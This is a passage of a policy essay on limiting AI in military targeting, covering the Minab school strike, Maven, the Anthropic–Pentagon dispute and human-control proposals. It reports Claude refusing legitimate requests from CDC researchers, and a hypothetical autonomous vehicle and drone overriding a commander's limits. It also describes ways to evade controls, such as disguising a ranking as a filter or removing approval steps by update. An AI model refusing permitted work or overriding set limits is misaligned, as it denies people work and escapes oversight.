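A ban on machine nomination would probably not have helped either. The site was in the database as a military facility before anyone gave it to Maven, so people had in effect already nominated it. A ban on machine ranking would have been more likely to help. Staff ranking the targets by hand would have seen the same label, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was already high on Centcom's list. But they would have worked more slowly and might have left Minab for a later day, when the children could have been at home. That would have been luck, since nobody proposes a ban on ranking to change the timing of attacks.

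A ban on AI analysis, the earliest of the three lines, would have left the old entry in place, because the entry almost certainly came from people. The ban might have helped indirectly, since staff without such software could not have expected it to find stale records, and some might have checked for themselves. But it would also have forbidden software that compares old labels with new pictures. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Linking the 2019 remark to the targeting database would have been a more direct remedy than any of the three bans, and it would have needed no AI.

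### The case for an early line

Minab is a poor example for defenders of an early line, because their main concern is software that sorts people. To find one man with a suspicious phone, a system has to examine everybody's phones. In the invented district, the vast majority of the people it searches are not fighters. A ban on nomination or prioritisation would still allow this search. Article 36 warns that such systems may promote surveillance that treats people en masse as objects to process, and describes "systematic social labelling for the purposes of violence". People who know that an army is watching for certain contacts may stop visiting relatives or calling a doctor, even if no attack comes.

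Early mistakes are also the hardest to see later. A lawyer reviewing a proposed strike can tell from the file that the bomb is too large for the street, but not that the target is a school if every page calls it a barracks. The American process has traditionally included analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and none of those who took part caught the wrong label at Minab. This is a strong reason to put more effort into analysis but a weaker reason to ban machines from it, since the people who did the analysis made the same kind of mistake.

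Some errors enter the software even earlier, during training. According to Responsible Statecraft, the law professor Laurie Blank uses the phrase "temporal accountability collapse" for cases where a classification error in training leads to a death years later. By then, the person who mislabelled the example may have left the army, and it may be impossible to trace the death back to that example.

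The most distinctive argument concerns consent. Article 36 wants international rules to recognise people's right to refuse the use of their personal data in military targeting systems. A woman who lets a phone company record her location so that she can make calls has not agreed to help an army decide which of her neighbours to bomb. Her data may contribute to a neighbour's death even if she is never at risk herself, because the system identifies unusual people by comparing them with records of ordinary people.

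Such a right is difficult to apply in war. An enemy fighter cannot plausibly claim that the other side must ignore his movements, and the army collects everyone's data because it does not know who the fighters are. Suppose that half of the district's inhabitants withdraw their data, and that fighters do so as often as everyone else. Under the strict threshold, the list shrinks to 1,350 fighters and 485 other people. The army wrongly lists half as many people, but it also finds half as many fighters, and the share of people listed wrongly stays the same. If the army treats refusal as suspicious, people who exercise the right will be worse off.

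The argument works better as a duty on companies that hold the data, which Article 36 also proposes. A phone company or an advertising firm can refuse to hand over everyone's location without knowing who is a fighter. This duty would stop people's own service providers from taking part, although an army could still intercept signals itself.

### Early lines that companies have drawn

Companies have already drawn a few lines at intelligence analysis. Google withdrew from the original Project Maven in 2018, after employees objected to helping the Pentagon analyse drone video. Its refusal to do military image analysis would in principle have protected anyone who lived under American drones, but Palantir took over the work.

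Microsoft's line concerns surveillance. In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told them the recordings had helped identify bombing targets. Microsoft reviewed the matter and in September cut off some cloud-storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, saying it does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

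As written, this rule protects civilians of every nationality, but it protected Palestinians only after journalists had exposed the archive, and only against the use of Microsoft's products. Microsoft also applied it to only some services, so other work for the Israeli military could continue. Still, this is the clearest case of a company acting on the connection between bulk surveillance and target lists.

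Anthropic's bar on mass domestic surveillance, one of the two conditions in its dispute with the Pentagon, is a sensible safeguard for privacy and democracy in the United States, but it does almost nothing to limit targeting. People in the United States have good reason to want it, because a government that can search everyone's movements and messages has a powerful means of controlling its opponents. But Americans at home are among the people least likely to appear on a list of targets for American missiles, and the condition would not prevent the Pentagon from using Anthropic's model to search the calls of everyone in an Iranian city.

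In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' red lines set a remarkably low bar and draw attention away from the decision-support tools they help build. Their criticism is aimed mainly at promises about fully autonomous weapons, but it also applies to a red line that covers only domestic surveillance, because the people these tools help select as targets live abroad.

### The case against

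A ban on AI analysis would be very broad, covering the vision model that counts trucks, the program that translates an intercepted message and the search engine that finds last year's report on a depot. Forecast International points out that only some of Maven's components are properly called artificial intelligence, so inspectors would have to decide which parts of an ordinary database count as AI. Armies would also have to give up tools they use for weather, logistics and defending their bases. Limiting the ban to analysis that leads to an attack would avoid this, but nobody knows in advance which analysis will lead to one.

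The connection to killing is also weaker at this step. After learning about the eleven trucks, a commander might bomb the shed, jam its radios, send her own convoy by another road or do nothing. An analyst who counts the trucks correctly has wronged nobody, even if the commander then uses the number unlawfully. This objection is persuasive for trucks but much less so for some claims about people. If software enters "probably a fighter" beside a man's name in a targeting database, the entry has few uses other than to make him a target. The connection to killing therefore varies within intelligence analysis, depending on what the software claims.

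The most serious objection is that a ban would rule out uses that protect civilians. Just Security considers it technically feasible for software to keep no-strike lists current as hospitals move and families flee, model how bombing a power station would affect the water supply, and speed up investigations after a strike. The article criticises the Pentagon for budgeting more than $13 billion for AI in 2026 with apparently no dedicated funding for such tools. Most of them are still proposals, so their benefits are hypothetical.

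One of the few official figures comes from a Pentagon report to Congress, which Shoker and Dorsey discuss. The report claims that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. In an Army exercise, these tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and a result from one exercise may not hold in a real city. Shoker and Dorsey add that saving time is different from improving accuracy, and ask why the military was not already using the tools if they work.

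The possible gain is still large, because even a fairly poor check can save lives if it covers buildings nobody would otherwise examine. The Center's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025. If validating one site took ten hours, nine people working eight-hour days could check about 50 sites in a week. If the time per site fell by 97 per cent, to 18 minutes, they could check all 1,000 targets of a campaign in less than five days. Suppose that 16 of the 1,000 are civilian sites with old labels. A slow method that catches 90 per cent of the wrong labels it examines, but covers only 50 sites, will probably catch one at most. A faster method that catches only 60 per cent but covers every site will catch nine or ten.

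As with ranking, the benefit disappears if the army uses the saved time to attack more sites, or if officers treat a fast check as a thorough one. Shoker and Dorsey point out that public evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths is poor, and they cite an Airwars count of nearly 1,700 civilians killed in Iran in the first 40 days. But they also note that when technology makes extra precautions feasible, the law may expect an army to take them. This counts against a ban on all AI analysis, which would forbid an army to use a tool that the rule of precautions might otherwise require.

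Protective software also needs data about civilians. It may use the same phone records to warn that thirty people sleep beside the depot that another program would use to search for suspects. A map of which homes are occupied at night could help planners avoid families or catch a man while he is with his family. The right to withhold data would reduce both dangers and protections, since somebody missing from the targeting system may also be missing from the map of civilians.

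### Narrower versions

A line at analysis is more plausible if it covers only part of the work. The table compares the full ban with three narrower rules.

| Rule | Minab school | Man who repairs phones | Counting families near the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI analysis | The old label stays | Software may not search for him | Forbidden |
| No bulk personal data in targeting | The old label stays | The army may not search everyone's phones | Allowed from images, forbidden from phone records |
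| No automated labelling of people as fighters | The old label stays | Software may report his three phones, but not that he is probably a fighter | Allowed |
| Software may only raise doubts about a target | Software could report the playground | Software may report that he repairs phones, but may not accuse him | Allowed |

A ban on *bulk personal data* would forbid armies from using whole populations' phone records, messages or movements in targeting. They could still track a known commander's phone, because they would have a specific reason to watch him. The ban addresses the worry about mass surveillance, and it would rule out a system like Lavender, which reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza. It would also remove a protection for civilians, because phone records can show that a building is full when satellite images cannot. An exception for anonymous head counts would restore some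 of that protection, but the army would still have to collect the records before anonymising them, and a commander under pressure might use the originals.

The ban on *automated labelling of people as fighters* would allow intelligence collection but restrict what software may infer from it. A program could report that a man has had three phones and shares a chat group with a known member of an armed group, but an analyst would have to decide what that means. An army could not avoid this rule, as it could a nomination ban, by calling a list of suspects "research". It might replace the word "fighter" with "associate" or a number, so the rule would have to cover any automated estimate of a person's membership or role in an armed group. The rule would also need an exception for recognising uniformed soldiers or people who are visibly firing, where the software reports what a camera shows and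 infers nothing from the person's habits.

Even then, software could arrange the facts so that only one conclusion seemed reasonable. It could show the analyst the chat group and the phones but not the repair shop. With 100,000 inhabitants to consider, she would still need some way to decide whose records to read. A filter for everyone who has changed phones three times would partly recreate the forbidden label, although she could see the rule and reject it.

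This is the most defensible red line of the narrower rules. It applies where analysis is most closely connected to killing and where concerns about dignity are strongest. It still allows AI to count trucks, translate messages and map civilians. It doesn't address mislabelled buildings, which is a real gap, but a rule about checking old records would do so without forbidding any kind of software.

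Under a rule that software may only raise doubts, a program could warn that a label is old or that children play in the yard, but could never supply a reason to attack. The rule is attractive because the program's mistakes would mostly spare lawful targets. But officers may begin to treat the absence of a warning as permission. If the program checks 1,000 sites and raises doubts about 12, they may stop looking at the other 988. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have made this mistake at Minab.

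## Whether each line can be enforced

These rules protect people only if someone can impose them and someone would notice a breach. States could agree on a treaty, a parliament or ministry could bind its own forces, and a supplier could write conditions into its contracts. Each of them sees only part of the targeting chain. Foreign governments can study wreckage and the outside of a weapon. A parliament can demand records, but it depends on the ministry that keeps them. A supplier knows how it built its software but may know nothing about how a customer uses it.

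### How an army could evade each line

Suppose a drone that hunts military trucks sends its operator a picture of each truck and waits for approval before attacking. A software update could make it wait ten seconds and then attack unless the operator objects. The update would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but the drone would look the same. An army could keep the approval step in peacetime, show it to visitors, and remove it in the first week of a war.

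Programmers can keep using a ranking after a ban by calling it a filter. Suppose the software originally sorted the 3,670 names from the invented district by score, and reviewers had time for the first 600. The new version hides every name below a certain score and lists the remaining 600 alphabetically, so reviewers read the same files as before. An inspector looking at the screen would see an alphabetical list, and would need the code or a set of test records to discover how the software chose the names.

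Relabelling is also the weak point of a ban on nomination, since staff can call a proposed target a suggestion for research. But this leaves statistical evidence, because anyone with access to the files can count how many of the suggestions became targets.

Intelligence analysis is the hardest step to monitor, because it happens on classified networks and often produces only text. An army that had promised not to let software label people as fighters could still put a scoring formula in a spreadsheet. It could also run a freely downloadable AI model, whose maker has no contract with the army and may never learn of the use.

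### Inspection, logs and investigation

Inspectors do best with things they can count. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases and count the warheads on selected missiles. There is little to count in software. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but a state that showed it would help its enemies learn to fool its weapons, and it could load different code the next day. Inspecting the hardware wouldn't be enough either. As with the drone in Zaporizhzhia, a missing radio link doesn't show who chose the target, and a drone with a link may never use it.

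Logs are a more promising way to enforce a line. A targeting system could record what the software proposed, which files the officer opened, how long she spent on them and what she decided. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack and give a treaty body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the file. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone later edits the file. An army accused of an unlawful attack could therefore produce the record and show that nobody had altered it.

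A fingerprint can't show that the record was true when it was made. An officer might leave a file open without reading it, or lend a colleague her password. But an auditor could easily spot some abuses from the log alone, such as an officer approving a name every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. The auditor would almost certainly have to come from the army's own country, because no state is likely to show its target files to an enemy.

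After a strike, investigators can use evidence that the army does not control, such as wreckage, satellite images and witnesses. They can establish that something went wrong much more easily than they can find the step where it did. In Minab, outsiders could show that American missiles had hit a school, but the account of the old database entry came from officials. Investigators have less evidence when the victim is one man in a house. His family may say he repaired phones while the army says he was a fighter, and only the army has the file.

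### Anthropic's exceptions as contract terms

Anthropic's attempt to enforce a line by contract is the best documented, because the dispute reached two federal courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most but kept those two.

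In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also called in the memorandum for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to the forum essay *When the Court Said Orwellian*.

Anthropic could have done very little about a breach. The California court described the two exceptions as "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model once the model is running on a Pentagon system. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the company can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The government did not dispute the evidence for any of this.

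If an officer had used Claude to help a drone choose its targets, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it. Claude might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would not have known about the refusal either.

A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product has to ask, and Anthropic seems to have done so once. According to media reports that the company gave the appeals court, it raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later cited an executive's questions about an operation as a reason to doubt that the company's software would keep working. By then, Amodei had told the Pentagon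 that the company had no objection to that use.

Michael also said that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. If Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have been poor for both sides, because commanders can't wait on the telephone during an attack, and a limit that the company can waive on request is a restriction rather than a red line.

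The two sides still describe the terms differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November 2026 that the terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. RedState, a conservative news site, says in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that the company had permitted weapons development. The California order confirms that the Pentagon's terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so they were at least much looser than Michael's remarks suggest.

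### The designation and the lawsuits

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that one threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the other implied Claude was essential to it. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the other, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person".

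The California court struck down the first designation on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its models. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

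The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation 2–1 on 25 September. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority relied instead on the company's control over training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the Pentagon will need new versions because, in the court's words, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law (quoted by Bot Mutiny).

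Part of the evidence was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency. That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident still shows that a model can refuse a legitimate request when nobody intended it to, which would matter a great deal in combat.

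Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law's reference to manipulation meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

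The ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to enforce a line. A customer can break a written promise. Training a model to refuse might prevent the prohibited use, but under the majority's reading it also makes the supplier a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Anthropic could afford the fight. It feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small maker of image-recognition software would probably accept the Pentagon's terms.

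### Claude in the Iran war

The day before the war began, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but his order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The military kept using the company's models to support operations, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

No public evidence shows that the Pentagon broke either of Anthropic's conditions in Iran, since neither covered finding or ranking foreign targets for people to approve. Anthropic could not have checked what happened, so if it said that it knew of no breach, this would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

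### OpenAI's terms and Google's former pledge

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for any lawful purpose, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Tying the limit to existing requirements weakens it, because the Pentagon's directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so the pending revision of the directive should not loosen the term. Anthropic's exception would have ruled out fully autonomous weapons whatever the directive allowed.

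OpenAI kept more technical control, however. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared staff involved. This restricts one kind of autonomous weapon, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot easily use a model in a distant data centre. It restricts target lists much less, because planners can produce them in an office with a good connection. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost the Pentagon's business, but outsiders cannot test the safeguards. If the safeguards blocked a use that the Pentagon wanted, OpenAI could face the same designation as Anthropic.

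Google once had a broader line than either company. Its 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Software that proposes people as targets arguably facilitates injury directly, so the pledge could have covered it even if a human approved every strike. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. The new principles commit Google to appropriate human oversight and refer to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but they don't list any forbidden weapons. Because the pledge was company policy and not a contract, Google could drop it without anyone else's agreement.

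### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to President Trump, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter an important technology endangers troops even if it means no harm. The appeals court gave weight to a similar concern in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the war. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

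This is a strong argument, partly because companies can refuse for bad reasons as well as good ones. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian warships. He may have been right, but he wasn't elected to make that decision. Also, if an army buys from twenty suppliers, each with its own ethical terms, its officers could end up not knowing all the rules that apply to them.

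The first argument for suppliers is that people may decline to make weapons even when making them is legal, and a company's staff don't lose that freedom by working together. Anthropic, which had trained and tested the model, also thought it too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. Under "any lawful use", the government decides both what the law allows and whether it has complied. Amodei gives the example of American agencies, which can buy detailed records of people's movements without a warrant because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with such data.

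Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (WFMD, a Maryland radio station). If so, the exceptions would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do at the time. The Pentagon objected to a company having the right to set them.

Elected governments should set the limits on lawful force, and a clause in a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a law, but that doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every lawful use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, but a refusal is a veto only if the buyer can't go elsewhere, and he had told Anthropic's leaders that the Pentagon had many other vendors. The government's case would be much stronger if one company made the only model that worked,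 or if a supplier secretly changed its software after the sale. The Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and bought from someone else, as Amodei had offered to help it do. It needed a better reason than a disagreement over terms to bar other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

### Whether a clear line is easier to verify

A ban on full autonomy is easy to state but may be hard to enforce, because a drone's compliance may depend on one software setting and the drone explodes a few minutes later, which can destroy the evidence. Limits on target prioritisation are harder to define, but violations may be easier to investigate because a target list stays on a server for weeks and dozens of people work with it.

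| Method | Full autonomy | Machine nomination and ranking | Machine analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspection | Can find a radio link, but not whether anyone must approve | Very little, since lists are on classified servers | Almost nothing |
| Logs read by a domestic auditor | Whether someone approved, when, and how quickly | Scores, cut-offs and acceptance rates | Which labels software wrote, if the army keeps a record |
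| Contract terms | Easy to write, but the supplier may never learn of a breach | Need a careful definition of ranking | Can forbid named uses, with the same blindness |
| Supplier-side safeguards | Cloud-only service keeps a model off drones without a link | A model may refuse to rank people, but planners can reword the request | A request to translate a message seldom reveals its purpose |
| Investigation after a strike | Possible if stored mission data survive | Needs the army's files | Can show that a label was wrong, but seldom why |

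Foreign governments would find the line at full autonomy only slightly easier to verify than the others. They can examine a captured drone, but they can see a target list only if someone leaks it. A treaty would therefore depend mostly on what each state was willing to reveal. It could still change behaviour, because officers and manufacturers in many countries would obey it without inspectors.

A domestic auditor with full access might find a ban on machine ranking of people easier to check than a ban on full autonomy. She could run the software on test records, compare its cut-offs with the order in which staff worked, and interview analysts. But a drone's human approval step might pass every workshop test and then be removed by an update at the front, where few auditors go.

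The clear line does help people inside the army recognise and report a breach. A drone operator whose approval button disappears knows at once that something has changed and can describe it to a journalist or a member of parliament in one sentence. An analyst who suspects that a filter is really a ranking has to explain how the software works before anyone will share her concern. This matters because much of what the public knows about Lavender and the Minab strike came from insiders. But if the button stayed on the operator's screen and her commander expected her to press it every ten seconds, she would have nothing to report.

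## Rules that set conditions instead of forbidding a step

An army that obeys a ban on AI at one step of the targeting chain can still make the same bad decision at another. Some writers would therefore allow AI at every step, provided that the people involved can still exercise judgement. How well this protects people depends on the conditions set.

### Control spread over many people

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, not only when somebody fires. She studied how NATO forces choose targets, partly by talking to more than fifty practitioners. Before the formal process starts, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets. She estimates that intelligence staff then do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. It is unclear what anyone would count to check that figure, but it fits the depot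 strike, in which the aircrew did very little of the choosing.

Her best example appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that does not state the organisation's official position. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Other staff have already checked that the target is lawful. She flies to the area, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and she presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

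If whoever fires must have meaningful human control, this routine mission arguably fails the test, although no software chose the target. Ekelhof thinks the test should instead be whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, which she calls *distributed control*. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes the same point with an imagined autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. It says investigators should ask about the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas, as well as the operator.

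In an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an early contributor to the idea of meaningful human control replies that it never meant physical control of a weapon and always included processes and doctrine. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But control can be spread over many people, as in the F-16 example, only if each of them exercises some of it. The pilot can reasonably trust the file because people vetted the compound. If software did the vetting and an officer only glanced at the result, the pilot would be relying on a check that nobody had really made.

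In *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate*, Shany argues that rules should depend on how armies use a system rather than its technical degree of autonomy. He cites a former Israeli chief of staff, who said that the Gospel system produced about 100 targets a day in May 2021, while human analysts used to produce about 50 a year. An officer may formally control such a system and still be unable to keep up with it. Shany also doubts that states will accept strict limits on systems their armies already depend on, which is a problem for conditions as well as bans.

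### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the idea of meaningful human control, which it defines as direct supervision by an operator who can intervene. It argues that such supervision slows down a machine that an army bought for its speed, and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. Its alternative follows *mission command*, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leaving the method to them. Under *meaningful human command*, a commander sets the machine's purpose, its limits and the risks she accepts, and she answers for the result, but she does not supervise each action.

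The researcher S. K. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for something closer to a medical directive, in which a patient writes down in advance what doctors may do if she can no longer speak. A commander would similarly approve well-defined actions for a weapon before using it. Hepworth and colleagues give the machine more freedom by letting it work out its own actions from the commander's intent.

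They illustrate the idea with a driverless vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to arrive, and takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

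Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for a rescue it probably is, because waiting beside the tree could kill the patient. The same freedom is much more dangerous in the drone that hunts military trucks. Suppose its operator has told it to ask before leaving the ten kilometres of road she has checked. The trucks turn off towards a village, the drone's link to her fails, and it follows them because its purpose is to destroy trucks. This puts the villagers at risk, and the operator's approval afterwards does not protect them.

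The proposal requires tested and certified bounds on a machine's behaviour. But in its own example the machine sets aside one of the commander's limits, so a rule for attacks would have to specify which limits a machine may never set aside. Meaningful human command resembles the ICRC's advice on how to restrict autonomous weapons if it includes such firm limits, but otherwise it permits much of what a ban on full autonomy would forbid. Hepworth and colleagues say the idea applies to all military AI, but it helps less with target lists, because a commander's intent, however clearly stated, doesn't show an officer whether the man on her screen is a fighter or repairs phones.

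### Conditions an army could follow

The proposals are useful only if they are written as rules about things people can test, count or look up, because an auditor cannot check whether an arrangement "supports judgement".

Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove that a targeting system is fit for use before they deploy it, instead of leaving others to show harm afterwards. AI companies mostly test their models in controlled conditions, often to compare them with rival models. Such tests reveal little about what a tired officer does with a model's answers when hundreds of files are waiting. Shoker and Dorsey would test the model together with its data and screens, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work.

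Trainers can test how well reviewers catch errors by hiding known mistakes in an exercise. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. Suppose trainers plant 50 wrong targets among the files of a cell working at wartime speed, and the reviewers catch 40. The best estimate is that they catch 80 per cent of such errors, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent. With 500 planted files and the same success rate, the range narrows to 76 to 83 per cent.

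Human Rights Watch warns in its June 2026 briefing that trying systems on real people in war is no substitute for testing them first, and that data from one conflict may be a poor test for another. A test pass should therefore apply only to the kind of target and the pace that the army tested, and should lapse when the software changes.

According to the briefing, the speed and scale of military systems must also stay within their users' cognitive capacities. A cap on how many targets each reviewer may approve in a shift would set a numerical limit. It would remove the backlog that gives reviewers a reason to hurry, though it would not make them read carefully. A minimum time per file would be easier to fake, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

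Reviewers would also need evidence that does not come from the machine's output, as under Article 36's primary-basis rule. Each file would have to name the sensor or informant behind every claim, so that reviewers would not count the same phone record twice.

Records should let an investigator trace a strike to the people and software behind it. For the F-16's bomb, they would include the names of those who vetted the compound and those who estimated the civilian harm. For a target that software proposed, they would also have to include the data and the software version used that day. Human Rights Watch wants victims to have accessible ways to seek redress, and seeking it would be very difficult without such records.

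The rules could be stricter for people than for objects. A strike on an enemy radar might require one reviewer and a clear image, while a strike on a man whom software has picked out by his habits might require an analyst's own investigation, a second source, and a commander who has read both.

An army could keep using its software while it put these rules in place, but the moratorium Human Rights Watch wants would require it to stop first. The conditions for lifting the moratorium also include explainable systems and a ban on using data gathered in violation of human rights.

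### A cell with 1,000 targets a day

Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits its systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Suppose a targeting cell receives that many. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 167 hours. Twenty-one people could do it in eight-hour shifts without breaks. If each person can read carefully for at most six hours a shift, the cell needs 28 reviewers on duty each day, each reading about 36 files, and a staff of about 40 to give everyone two days off a week.

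| Time per target | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on duty, at six hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 28 |
| 10 minutes, by two reviewers separately | 333 | 56 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 167 |

In exercises, about 20 people using Maven did the work of roughly 2,000 staff, so forty reviewers is a small number by comparison. A general who says the military can't spare ten minutes per target means that he wants to use the staff elsewhere.

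The cell needs many more people if some of the targets are human. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are guns, radars and vehicles, and the other 100 are men whom the software has picked out from phone records. The objects need 25 reviewers. If an analyst takes a full working day to find independent evidence about one man, the 100 men need another 100 analysts, so the cell needs 125 people on duty instead of 28. With only 28, it can review all the objects and investigate three men. The other 97 men have to wait, and the software proposes 100 more the next day.

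When the targets are people, these conditions have almost the same effect as a ban on machine nomination. The army is not allowed to attack most of the men the software proposes, because nobody has had time to find out who they are. But the software's ranking probably still determines which three men the analysts investigate.

### Objections

A commander with 1,000 targets and too few reviewers will soon question the cap of 36. Raising it to 40 seems harmless, as does going from 40 to 45. By the time it reaches 72, each file gets five minutes of review instead of ten, though nobody decided to halve the time. Human Rights Watch fears that the standard of civilian protection will drift downwards in this way. The cuts to civilian-protection staff support that worry, as does Shoker and Dorsey's report that Hegseth has called safety and legal practices "operational risks" and ordered a second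 "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the Iran war. Governments can also abandon bans, but they usually have to announce or hide the change.

Conditions are also harder to write and check than a ban. Ten minutes is arbitrary, since it is too long for a tank in clear video and far too short for a man with three phones. An army can stretch the cap tenfold by approving a column of ten trucks as one target, and it can pass its own fitness test by making the planted mistakes obvious. To catch all this, an auditor would need the test files, the shift rosters and the sources behind each claim, whereas to check a ban on full autonomy she mainly needs to find out whether anyone approved the attack.

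The most fundamental objection is that good procedures can make people comfortable with something they should refuse. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people kept the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Following those steps, however carefully, would not satisfy anyone who believes that a machine must never choose whom to kill. A temporary moratorium has a similar problem, although Human Rights Watch also suggests that states discuss red lines.

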